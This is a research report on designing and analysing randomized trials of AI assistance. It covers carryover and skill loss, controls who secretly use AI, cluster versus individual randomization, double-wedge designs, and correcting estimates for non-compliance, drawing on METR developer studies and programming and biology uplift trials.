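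Agents also made time harder to measure. Developers often turned to something unrelated while an agent worked on a task, and then struggled to report how long that task had taken. Counting the whole wait makes AI look slower than it is. The trial could also miss much of the benefit of running several agents at once. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of work that seven of its staff had done with Claude Code, and estimated that they finished those tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as without AI. These are soft upper bounds, partly because people give AI tasks that they would otherwise not do at all. The person with the largest estimated saving kept more than two main agents running on average, while the others mostly used one at a time.

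Parallel work could contaminate the unaided arm. If a developer works on an unaided task from the same trial while waiting for an AI agent, and keeps stopping to check on the agent, the unaided task takes longer. Its recorded time would then include some of the time taken up by using AI.

### Withheld tasks and rusty skills

Most of these problems are forms of selection, which affects who or what enters or stays in the trial. Contamination affects how participants perform during the trial, and it can bias the result in the opposite direction from selection.

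Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her 10 hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of six ordinary tasks and seven hours on each of four tedious ones. With AI, all ten would take her 66 hours instead of 100, a saving of 34%. But she submits only the ordinary tasks, because she does not want to risk having to do the tedious ones by hand. Suppose also that months of AI use have made her slower without it, so that every task takes her 11 hours by hand.

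| Tasks submitted | Her unaided skill | Average time unaided | Average time with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | Unchanged | 10 hours | 6.6 hours | 34% |
| Six ordinary | Unchanged | 10 hours | 9 hours | 10% |
| Six ordinary | Slower | 11 hours | 9 hours | 18% |
| All ten | Slower | 11 hours | 6.6 hours | 40% |

The 10% in the second row is correct for the six ordinary tasks in the trial, but it is much less than the 34% AI saves her across all her work. The estimate in the third row is closer to 34% only because a second error partly offsets the first, and it is less accurate for the six tasks.

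Abandoning tasks after random assignment can bias the comparison. Tasks that a developer withholds before assignment are missing from both arms, so the remaining ones can still be compared fairly. But if she abandons hard tasks only when working without AI, the aided arm is left with a larger share of hard tasks, and AI looks slower than it is. This had little effect in the first trial. Developers failed to finish seven unaided and six aided tasks that they had committed to, and those who finished all their tasks were still 21% slower with AI.

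METR calls its late-2025 estimate a likely lower bound on the true effect of AI. That would follow if selection were the only important problem. But METR's list of problems does not include a loss of unaided skill, which would make AI look better than it is, as in the last row of the table. Such a loss would bias an estimate of the global effect τ, but not an estimate of the harm from an outage.

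A developer who has left most coding to AI agents for six months may have become slower at coding by hand, and will also be more reluctant to submit a task that might have to be done that way. One participant compared unaided work to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. A developer could feel this way without having become any slower, so reluctance alone is not evidence of lost skill. But if the developers who have lost the most skill are also the most likely to refuse to take part, any check for skill loss among those who remain would underestimate it.

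We can't recover the missing tasks from the data, but the tasks developers submitted give a hint. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by an outside blogger, finds an overall speed-up of 6%. It was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. So developers had some idea of where AI would help, which means their choice of tasks could bias the result. TFD then estimated a speed-up of about 20% by assuming that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones in the data that gained most. TFD chose these assumptions to produce a high estimate, but the true speed-up could be higher still if developers withheld tasks unlike any they submitted, such as those that would take 20 hours without AI.

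### Learning an unfamiliar library

The METR trials don't show whether AI use makes programmers worse at working alone. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested the related question of whether programmers learn less when they have AI. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half had a chatbot that could see their code and write the full solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

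The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01), a gap of about 15 percentage points. The paper describes the gap as 17%, and Anthropic, which makes Claude and ran the fellowship under which Shen did the work, gives averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for controls. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Controls had more practice at this, since the median control ran into three errors during the tasks and the median AI user ran into one.

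Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the chatbot.

| How they used AI | People | Quiz score | Time on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
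| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The scores differ widely, but the groups are tiny and people chose their own way of using the chatbot. Those who kept asking it to fix their code were the slowest and scored lowest, so they may have found the tasks harder. The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the controls, which suggests that having AI did not reduce their learning, but not that it taught them more. Only the two people in the top-scoring group were well above the control average.

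This is missed learning, as with the students in the previous section, so the result applies less to developers with five years on the same project than to people new to the code. In a task-level trial with such people, someone who had let the AI handle the first few tasks would reach the next unaided task knowing little about the library, which would make the AI seem more useful than it was. The size of that bias is unclear, because Shen and Tamkin tested people with a quiz and did not measure how long they needed for a further task.

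Shen and Tamkin's chatbot also required people to ask questions and copy code, and they expect agents to be worse for learning because agents leave even less for the programmer to do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. The evidence over longer periods is only observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs that people were using AI in place of practice were associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the teams for two major international contests.

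Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping their control group from using AI. In their first pilot, with 39 people, 35% of controls used it, some by pasting in the instructions and copying back the result. In the second, with 107 people, they warned participants more explicitly, but about 25% of controls still used it. Participants also used AI on the quiz, which would hide any difference in what they had learned. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording, and observed no AI use among controls in the two pilots they ran there.

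The last of those pilots also suggests that the choice of task can affect the measured benefit of AI. Participants in the control group struggled with ordinary Python syntax, only 60% of them finished both tasks, and the AI group was significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main experiment, and the AI group was no longer significantly faster.

### Measuring without an unaided arm

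Researchers have since looked for ways to study AI's effect without asking developers to give it up. The easiest is to ask developers how much AI helps. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR doubts these figures are so large, because participants in its first trial misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed.

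Another approach is to compare companies that adopted AI at different times. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, did this with records from 718 firms. Coding productivity rose after adoption, but the gains were only partly reflected in the software the firms produced. When firms used AI agents, one cause was code review, in which a colleague checks each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions.

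Reviewing colleagues' AI-written code is a form of spillover between people, and it could distort a trial inside a single firm even if every developer followed the assignment. Unaided developers who do this review have less time for their own work, so they would look slower and the AI would look better, even if it had only moved work from one arm to the other. Comparing whole firms includes the time spent on review in the result, but it depends on the assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar trends.

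According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR has also studied the pace of AI research at Anthropic, using internal performance data, staff surveys and interviews.

METR's newest experiment, a pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, and because METR set the task, participants could not withhold it from the study. But the result compares only the two models, so it cannot show how much faster people work with either one than without AI.

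## Choosing what to randomize and in what order

A trial of how much AI helps, unlike METR's newest pilot, needs people to do some work without AI. Its designer must decide how closely to mix that work with AI-aided work. For example, one person can switch between the two from task to task, or a whole hospital can go without AI for a year. Closer mixing requires fewer participants, but it gives AI use more ways to affect the unaided work.

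### Switching by task or by day

Task-level randomization compares each person with themselves, so differences in ability between people hardly affect the result. A trial can therefore use few participants, which helps when they are hard to recruit, as surgeons are. But the design doesn't prevent carryover, and colleagues can still pass on what they learn. The result is close to the immediate effect δ if only a small share of tasks has AI, though a 10:90 split needs about 2.8 times as many tasks as an even split for the same precision.

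Some trials randomize whole days instead. *Enhanced PeriOperative Care and Health protection programme*, the protocol of a Dutch trial on preventing infections after abdominal surgery, assigns each hospital one form of care per day, so a team treats all of that day's patients alike. The trial randomizes days rather than hospitals because hospitals differ in how well they already prevent infections, and randomizing them would have required more patients. In an AI trial, day blocks would save staff from turning the software on and off between patients, and would prevent mix-ups and same-day spillover by putting everyone at work that day in the same arm. But a radiologist working without the software on Tuesday still remembers what it showed her on Monday. Patients seen on the same day may also have similar results for reasons unrelated to the software, so the trial needs many days as well as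 many patients.

If carryover fades quickly, the analysis can leave out the days just after a switch. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) does this for experiments that turn a treatment on and off over time, comparing only units that have just spent two periods in a row in the same condition. In one of its simulations, a treated period raises the outcome by 1 if it follows an untreated period and by 3.5 if it follows a treated one, while an untreated period that follows a treated one is still 0.5 higher than normal. In this report's terms, δ is 1, λ is 0.5 and τ is 3.5. If a fair coin decided the condition in every period, comparing all treated periods with all untreated ones would give 2. Comparing only the units that had stayed in one condition gives the correct 3.5 but discards half the data.

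The discarded days help estimate λ and Δ. Comparing unaided days that follow an aided day with unaided days that follow an unaided day gives λ, and the same comparison among aided days gives Δ. Day blocks can therefore estimate all four effects, but only if no effect lasts longer than a block.

### Crossovers and washout

A crossover also compares people with themselves, but each person switches only once. The result is close to δ with short periods and closer to τ with long ones, in both cases minus half of any carryover into unaided work. The first period alone is a person-level trial, and is free of carryover if nobody had used the AI before. A researcher who distrusts the second period can analyze only the first, but will then have too few participants, because a crossover recruits fewer people and measures each one twice.

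Washout periods come from drug trials. The body clears a drug at a known rate, so after enough time the patient returns to baseline, unless the drug has cured the disease. Radiologists do not forget what they learned from the AI at a known rate, and in the time it took them to forget it, they would forget other things too.

A washout can still remove the temporary effects of AI use. If endoscopists search less carefully once they are used to the detection boxes, a few weeks without the boxes may restore the habit, as may have happened in the Norwegian colonoscopy study. A gap also gives people time to get over the irritation of losing a tool and, when a trial shows the same cases twice, to forget the answers.

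But a longer washout is not always better. Suppose AI use lowers unaided accuracy by 6 points through reduced vigilance, and this loss halves every week, while learning from the AI permanently raises unaided accuracy by 3 points. Immediately after the AI period, λ is −3, so the crossover overstates δ by 1.5 points. After one week, the two effects cancel out and the crossover estimate is correct. After two weeks, λ is +1.5 and the crossover understates δ by 0.75 points. As the gap grows longer, the understatement approaches 1.5 points. A designer can find out which effects are present by running a pilot that tests some people without AI at several intervals after they use it.

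Participants also drop out during washouts. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, 10 of the 34 people who started with AI did not return for the unaided session, and 7 of the 34 who started without AI did not return for the aided one. The difference could easily be chance, but if the people who dropped out were those who had come to rely on the AI most, the trial would miss their carryover.

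### Keeping each person in one arm

Person-level randomization estimates the global effect τ over a period as long as the trial. The unaided arm contains no carryover from the trial, however long carryover lasts. The design does not stop controls from using AI on their own or hearing about it from colleagues. Without further measurements, it also cannot separate τ into δ and Δ or estimate λ.

It also needs more people. Several results from one radiologist tell us less than the same number from different radiologists, because she is consistently better or worse than average. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures this similarity within a person or group, from 0 for none to 1 for identical results. Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues (2021), in *Contamination*, give the standard formula for how much it inflates the sample when a trial randomizes sets of *m* results together:

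1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With 28 decisions per person and an ICC of 0.05, the inflation is 2.35. Relative to task-level randomization, it is slightly higher, about 2.5, because a task-level trial removes differences between people. So if 36 radiologists were enough for a task-level trial, a person-level trial would need nearly 90.

An unaided test at the start recovers much of this loss. If scores on it correlate 0.7 with scores at the end, adjusting for them nearly halves the number of participants needed (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends collecting such data before randomization, since measurements taken afterwards can introduce bias. For example, someone who has just learned they will not get the AI may not try as hard on the test.

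A second unaided test at the end gives λ by comparing people who had AI throughout with people who never did. The trial's ordinary tasks still give τ, so adding two short tests is enough to measure both what the AI adds and how it affects people's own skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, which sets out a protocol for studying how people check claims with AI, says the final test should use new cases, because old ones partly test memory, and that both arms should have the same access to other resources, such as web search. Testing after a delay shows which effects last. Each test also gives people practice without AI, so frequent tests could prevent the loss of skill that the trial is meant to detect.

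The protocol also includes people who spend the practice period on something unrelated. Suppose the AI group ends with 66% correct, the unaided group with 70%, and the people who did not practice with 62%. Then λ is −4, but the AI users still did better than they would have without any practice. If the AI group had scored 58%, practicing with AI would have been worse than not practicing. Comparing final scores with scores on an equally difficult first test would show whether anyone's performance had declined.

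### Tolerating contamination or randomizing groups

If people are randomized individually, the radiologist can tell a control colleague about the collarbone, which contaminates the control arm. Randomizing whole departments prevents this, as long as departments rarely talk to each other. It also estimates the version of τ that a hospital would get from buying the software for everyone, including anything colleagues learn from one another. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* accepts that wanting to estimate this total effect is a good reason to randomize groups, but advises randomizing individuals wherever possible, because a needlessly large or biased trial exposes people to research for no benefit.

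The alternative is to accept some contamination and recruit more people. The sample a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so diluting the effect from τ to (1 − c)τ multiplies the sample by 1/(1 − c)², where *c* is again the share of controls who get the full benefit of the AI. If that share is 20%, the trial needs 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as many people. That is fewer than it would need if it randomized clusters of 20 with an ICC of 0.05 (1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many), but more than with clusters of 10 (1.45 times).

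The table applies these factors to a trial that would need 400 results without contamination or clustering. The last two rows use Hemming and colleagues' formulas for groups that change condition. They assume that each group provides 20 new results per period and that results from different periods are 80% as strongly correlated as results from the same period.

| Design | Factor | Results needed | Groups needed |
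|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no contamination | 1 | 400 | – |
| Individuals, 20% of controls use AI | 1.56 | 625 | – |
| Clusters of 10 | 1.45 | 580 | 58 |
| Clusters of 20 | 1.95 | 780 | 39 |
| Cluster crossover, two periods | 1.15 | 460 | 12 |
| Stepped wedge, four steps | 3.34 | 1,335 | 14 |

The cluster crossover looks like a bargain, but it brings back carryover, because every group that starts with AI later works without it.

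The break-even rate of contamination (*c*) is 1 − 1/√(inflation from clustering). With the same ICC, an individually randomized trial could tolerate 17% contamination for clusters of 10, 28% for clusters of 20, and about 80% for clusters of 500. Partial benefits count in proportion, so if 40% of controls get half the benefit from colleagues, *c* is 20%.

*A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers trials of complex mental health treatments, found that typically about one in eight controls received the treatment being tested. That rate would multiply the required sample size by only 1.31. Contamination can be much higher in AI trials. In Shen and Tamkin's first two programming pilots, enough controls used AI that the required sample size would be multiplied by 2.37 and 1.78, respectively.

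Randomizing clusters would not have helped in those pilots, however, because the participants were strangers who opened a chatbot on their own. Only contamination that comes from other participants is a reason to randomize groups. If 20% of controls would use AI on their own, randomizing clusters of 20 does not prevent this, and the required sample size is multiplied by 1.95 for clustering and 1.56 for contamination, or about 3 in total.

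Torgerson (2001), in *Contamination in trials*, illustrates the drawbacks of clustering with a trial of counselling for people at high risk of heart disease. The trial randomized clusters, so it needed 2,000 participants to detect a fall in smoking from 50% to 41%. Individual randomization would have needed 1,282. With all 2,000 people randomized individually, the trial could have detected a fall of 7 points, so it could have tolerated about 20% contamination. The trial also recruited nearly twice as many people to its control arm, where taking part was more attractive, and the people in the counselling arm were healthier at the start.

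This *recruitment bias* arises when people decide whether to take part after they know their group's assignment. An AI trial could easily have the opposite imbalance, since many developers in METR's second trial did not want to work without AI. Hemming and colleagues cite reviews estimating that between 20% and 40% of cluster trials are at risk of recruitment bias. Enrolling everyone before assigning the groups avoids this problem, but the groups may still differ. Torgerson describes a breast-screening trial that randomized 87 medical practices with 50,000 women, yet its arms differed in social class.

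Hemming and colleagues and Torgerson all conclude that individual randomization is often the better choice despite contamination. *Contamination in trials of educational interventions* reached a similar conclusion from simulations, in which individually randomized trials usually had more statistical power and cluster trials were sometimes just as biased. But Hemming and colleagues assume that contamination can only dilute the effect, so that the estimated effect is a lower limit on the true one. This assumption fails when using AI makes controls worse at unaided work, and a larger sample cannot correct that kind of bias, as *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* points out.

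Even plain dilution matters when the trial is meant to measure the size of the effect. A diluted result may be enough to show that the software works, but not to decide whether it is worth its price.

### Starting and stopping at different times

In a stepped wedge, where groups start using AI one after another, all unaided work comes from people who have not yet used it. On any date, comparing groups that have just started with those still waiting gives δ, and comparing long-standing users with new ones gives Δ. The design can't estimate λ because nobody stops using AI. It suits a hospital that has already decided to introduce AI everywhere but can't train all its staff at once.

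The main weakness of a stepped-wedge design is that aided work becomes more common as the trial goes on, so a general improvement over time can look like an effect of AI unless the analysis separates the two. By the last step, no one is still working without AI to serve as a comparison. Hemming and colleagues criticize a stepped-wedge trial in Uganda that gave pregnant women a drug to take at home against heavy bleeding after birth. It had 2,466 participants but only six health facilities, and the two arms differed in size and in how many women had HIV or anaemia, which suggests recruitment bias. By their calculation, randomizing individual women would have been more efficient unless contamination exceeded about 50%.

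Researchers can also stagger the starting dates of individuals. Basse, Ding and Toulis (2019), in *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation*, worked out how to do this for treatments that lose their effect with repetition, such as promotional emails that people learn to ignore. Wang and Baiocchi add people who stop at staggered times, people who always have AI and people who never do. They call the result a *stepped double wedge*. Here is a version with three weeks, using the radiologists' accuracy from the earlier example:

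| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Accuracy in week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always aided | AI | AI | AI | 75% |
| Stops in week 3 | AI | AI | No AI | 65% |
| Stops in week 2 | AI | No AI | No AI | Not used |
| Starts in week 2 | No AI | AI | AI | Not used |
| Starts in week 3 | No AI | No AI | AI | 70% |
| Never aided | No AI | No AI | No AI | 60% |

Each effect in week 3 is a difference between two cells in that column:

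| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global, τ | Always aided − never aided | 75 − 60 = 15 points |
| Immediate, δ | Starts in week 3 − never aided | 70 − 60 = 10 points |
| Habituation, Δ | Always aided − starts in week 3 | 75 − 70 = 5 points |
| Skilling, λ | Stops in week 3 − never aided | 65 − 60 = 5 points |

All six groups contribute in week 2. People who will stop in week 3 have the same history as those who are always aided, and people who will start in week 3 have the same history as those who never are, so the analysis can combine each pair of groups. Every comparison is between people working in the same week, so trends over time do not bias it. The analysis does not need to assume that effects grow linearly with AI use, but it does assume that participants do not influence one another. Where they do, Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning these schedules to whole groups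 of participants rather than to individuals.

In their original version, each column is a single decision. A trial with 28 decisions, the median, would then need 56 schedules, with at least one person on each. Using weeks as columns keeps the number of schedules manageable, but δ then becomes the effect of a first week with AI, including whatever people learn during it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest storing each clinician's schedule in the hospital's software, which would show or hide the recommendation automatically.

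The smallest double wedge has two periods and four groups. It is a crossover with two more groups, one that has AI in both periods and one that never has it. Wang and Baiocchi's formula for minimizing the worst-case error assigns about 31% of participants to never having AI, 25% to always having it, 25% to having it only in the second period and 18% to having it only in the first. The never-aided group is the largest because three of the four comparisons use it. A person-level trial can become this design if a final session gives AI to a random part of each arm and withholds it from the rest.

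However, this design estimates each effect from only some of the participants. In the last period of this two-period version, 57% of them contribute to the estimate of τ, compared with everyone in a person-level trial. With five periods, the share falls to 27%. A researcher who wants to estimate only τ should therefore keep each person in one arm throughout.

Wang and Baiocchi also used simulations to find out when the double wedge estimates τ more accurately than task-level randomization, counting both bias and random error. The simulations use their three models of changing reliance, and the task-level trial provides AI on half the tasks. The coefficient for earlier AI use is 5, 10 or 20 percentage points, representing weak, medium or strong carryover. The table shows roughly how many decision-makers the double wedge needs to be the more accurate design.

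| What changes with use | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias grows | 3,678 | 833 | 175 |
| Reliance becomes better calibrated | 1,247 | 260 | Ahead at every size tried |
| Alert fatigue grows | Never ahead in the range tried | Never ahead in the range tried | 5,827 |

With 89 participants, as in the median trial, task-level randomization would do better in most of these cases despite its bias. But the simulations leave out contamination of the unaided arm. If AI use improved both aided and unaided work, the task-level estimate would be more biased, and the double wedge would need fewer participants to outperform it. The thresholds also apply only to τ, and a researcher who wants to estimate λ may need the double wedge even in a smaller trial.

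### Giving people different shares of AI use

A trial can also keep task-level randomization but vary the share of aided tasks from person to person. Raji and Liu point to labour-market experiments in which economists first randomized the share of job seekers who would get help in each area, then chose the individuals. In an AI trial, each decision-maker takes the place of an area. If the effects are linear in the share, comparing decision-makers with different shares gives all four effects, as the earlier example with 20% and 80% showed.

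A third share lets researchers check whether unaided accuracy changes in a straight line with the share of tasks on which people have AI. Suppose unaided accuracy is 60% until people have AI on more than 60% of tasks, when it drops to 54%. A trial with shares of 40% and 80% would find unaided accuracies of 60% and 54%. A straight line through those points implies that people who never had AI would score 66%, and that λ is −15 when it is really −6. Adding people who never have AI would show that the true starting point is 60%. Also adding people who always have it would include an ordinary person-level trial in the design, so τ would no longer depend on the straight-line assumption.

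This reduces precision, because the participants are spread over more conditions and differences between people again affect comparisons of one share with another. The loss is worth accepting when a hospital can choose the share. If skill falls only with heavy use, for instance, the hospital could keep some days free of AI.

### Matching the design to the question

The table applies to trials whose participants have not used the AI before. If participants have already used it, even a person-level trial measures only the effect of further use.

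| Question | Expected effect of earlier AI use | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI help the first time someone uses it? | Little change over a few tasks | Task-level, with AI on a small share of tasks |
| Does AI help the first time someone uses it? | Change after a single use | Person-level, with one task each |
| Would AI help if people always had it? | Lasting change, but little contact between participants | Person-level, with an unaided test first |
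| Would AI help if people always had it? | Lasting change that participants pass on | Clusters, if the spillover they prevent is above the break-even rate or could exaggerate the benefit |
| Would AI help if people always had it, when few participants are available? | Change that builds up and fades within days | Day blocks, leaving out days just after a switch, or a crossover with long periods and a washout |
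| Does AI use improve or erode unaided work? | Change in either direction | Person-level, with unaided tests before and after |
| Does the benefit grow or fade with use? | Change in aided work | Staggered starts |
| What would introducing the AI do, and what would an outage do later? | Change in both aided and unaided work | Four groups over two periods, or a longer double wedge with several hundred people |
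| How much AI use is too much? | Change that depends on the share of aided work | Random shares, including people with no AI |

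## Keeping the unaided arm unaided

All of these designs assume that people assigned to work without AI do so. A trial therefore needs ways to prevent AI use among controls, and an analysis that accounts for those who use it anyway.

### Deciding what counts as AI

"No AI" is a vague rule for a control group now that search engines show AI summaries above their results and word processors suggest text. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a revised interview study, reports that some trials limit controls to basic internet search or other tools without AI, while others give them human experts or alternative software. One interviewee noted that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, so a trial of Copilot may measure its advantage over autocomplete rather than over programming without assistance.

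Whether the control arm should keep AI features that are already part of everyday software depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A hospital that wants to add a chatbot to computers whose search engine already shows AI summaries should leave the summaries on in both arms. A trial of whether AI lets novices do something they otherwise couldn't needs to turn them off, or controls will have a weaker version of the treatment. In both cases, participants and readers of the results need a list that marks each tool participants might encounter as allowed or forbidden, including search summaries, autocomplete and the assistants built into email and office software.

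A rule is also less reliable when participants have to remember to follow it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices computer-based biology problems, with or without language models. It told controls to avoid Google's AI summaries by using the "Web" tab, which is easy to forget in a task that can last 13 hours. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) blocked the summaries instead.

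### Prevention and what it costs

Hong and colleagues ran one of the most tightly controlled trials of this kind. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five practical tasks, such as growing cells. Controls could use the internet, and the treatment arm could also use language models. The researchers supplied laptops and phones, kept the arms in separate rooms and recorded which programs and websites people used. Firewalls blocked all known AI tools for controls. The researchers also blocked controls' email and messaging so that nobody could send them advice, and let them read online forums but not post questions. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 controls reported occasional AI use, in no more than a quarter of sessions.

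These measures made the setting less realistic, because most people learning a practical skill can ask a friend for help. They also limited participation to people who were free four hours a day, five days a week, and 81% of participants were undergraduates. Few surgeons or senior developers could commit that much time, and on a supplied laptop they would not have the files and settings they normally use.

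Supervision is cheaper when the task is short. Contractor and Reyes had students put their phones away and posted two proctors in each computer lab to note any forbidden use on seating charts. Only about 1% of controls used AI. But people may work harder than usual when someone is watching, and few trials can pay for proctors over several months.

Online trials can use screen recordings instead, as Shen and Tamkin did in their later pilots. Some people will refuse to share their screens, some employers will forbid it, and a recording won't show whether a participant used a chatbot on their phone. Logs from the trial's own chatbot miss even more. Zhang and colleagues logged every request to the models on their platform, but acknowledge that participants could have used other models outside it.

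The way participants are paid can reduce the temptation to cheat. Zhang and colleagues point out that most people doing their written tasks were in-person staff on hourly wages with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to break the rules. They also had less reason to try hard, and if controls gave up sooner than people with AI, the benefit of AI would look too large. Paying for performance makes effort more realistic but gives controls a motive to cheat, as Paskov and colleagues note. One compromise is an hourly wage plus a bonus for finishing the trial as instructed. Another is to pay controls for performance but rank them only against one another. Cruces and colleagues set payments this way in their Argentine experiment, comparing each person with others who had the same access to AI and a similar level of education. Telling controls in advance that they won't be ranked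 against people with AI would remove one reason to cheat.

Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also recommend an "amnesty" after the trial, in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty. Researchers should announce it only once the work is finished, since people who expect forgiveness have less reason to comply. Even with an amnesty, many may not admit it. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on the crowd-work platform Prolific in which 31 people's work showed near-certain signs of AI, such as text pasted from ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 of them admitted using it in a follow-up survey. If controls in the laboratory trial had been equally reluctant, the 4 who reported AI use would imply that about 11 of the 76 had used it. They were probably more candid, because they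 were not paid for results.

### How often controls use AI

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used language models to summarize research abstracts. A later experiment on Prolific tested ways to prevent this with 720 people. A classifier trained to recognize AI text put AI use at 27.6% when there were no restrictions and 24.0% when the instructions asked people not to use it. When the researchers also showed the abstract as an image, so its text couldn't be copied, the estimate fell to 15.9%. Using an image would probably prevent less AI use today, because chatbots can read images.

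Among summaries that the classifier judged to be human, the direct request also reduced the share of essential keywords kept by 6.2%. Veselovsky and colleagues take this as a sign that the request lowered quality. The drop may also mean that fewer AI-written summaries were slipping past the classifier, since these tended to keep more keywords. Veselovsky and colleagues also warn that strict measures can make the remaining AI use harder to detect. For example, a trial that disables pasting can no longer use pasted text as a clue.

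| Study | Setting | Controls who used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | One supervised hour | About 1% |
| Hong and colleagues | Eight weeks in a laboratory, AI blocked | 5%, by their own report |
| Cruces and colleagues | Online | 13%, estimated |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Online, asked directly not to use AI | 24%, estimated |
| Shen and Tamkin, first two pilots | Online | 35%, then 25% after clearer warnings |

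The studies measured AI use in different ways, so small differences between them mean little. But the supervised trials had far less AI use than most of the online trials.

### Why dropping rule-breakers backfires

Removing controls who used AI from the analysis undoes the balance that random assignment created, though some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommend it. People who break the rules differ from people who follow them, and the aided arm contains the same kind of people. Researchers can't identify them there, because everyone in that arm was supposed to use AI, so they can remove them only from the control arm.

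Suppose AI adds 10 points to the score of anyone who uses it, and that weaker participants are the most tempted to cheat.

| Participants | Share of each arm | Score without AI | Score in aided arm | Score in control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI whatever their assignment | 30% | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Follow their assignment | 60% | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Never use AI | 10% | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Whole arm | 100% | 55 | 64 | 58 |

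Dropping the controls who used AI raises the control average to 61.4 and leaves an apparent benefit of only 2.6 points. Also dropping people in the aided arm who did not use AI lowers the apparent benefit to 1.9 points. Comparing everyone who used AI with everyone who did not, regardless of assignment, gives −2.5 points, which makes a helpful tool look harmful. If the rule-breakers were instead the strongest participants, scoring 80 alone and 90 with AI, dropping them from the control arm would make the benefit look like 14.6 points.

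The laboratory trial shows how much a result can depend on which participants are included in the analysis. Among everyone assigned, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of controls (p = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues rightly treated the first comparison as the main one, because having AI could affect who keeps attending. Their conclusions did not change when they left out the four controls who reported AI use, which is reasonable as a check when so few people are involved.

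### Correcting for AI use

The alternative is to compare everyone as assigned, called an *intention-to-treat* analysis. In the example, this gives 64 − 58 = 6 points, which is the effect of being offered AI when some people ignore the offer and some who weren't offered it find it elsewhere. A school that can permit AI but can't make students use it may need this number.

To estimate the effect of using AI, divide by the difference in use between the arms. Here 90% of the aided arm and 30% of controls used it, a difference of 0.6:

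6 / 0.6 = 10 points

The result is the *complier average causal effect*, the average effect on people whose AI use follows their assignment. Everyone else would make the same choice about using AI in either arm, so the whole 6-point difference must come from the 60% who follow their assignment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the as-assigned comparison first and this estimate as a secondary check.

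In the student trial by Contractor and Reyes, being assigned to the group allowed to use AI raised AI use by only 65.9 percentage points, because many students in that group did not use it. Assignment to that group raised scores on the immediate test by 7.2 points, and the estimated gain from actually using AI was 10.4 points.

The estimate does not cover people who would use AI regardless of their assignment. They may be the ones who benefit most, but the trial has no unaided results to compare theirs with. Division also widens the margin of error, so 6 ± 4 points becomes 10 ± 6.7. The method assumes that nobody does the opposite of what they are told, for instance by using AI only because the trial forbids it.

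Researchers also have to measure AI use accurately. If 45% of controls had used AI and researchers detected only 30%, the correct calculation would be 6/0.45, or 13.3 points. In the Argentine experiment, 31% of controls left the page at some point, and Cruces and colleagues estimate that 13% used AI, which leaves a gap in use of about 70 percentage points. If that gap was the same at both levels of education, the as-assigned gain of 1.24 SD for less-educated participants would become about 1.8 SD. If every control who left the page had used AI, it would be about 2.4 SD.

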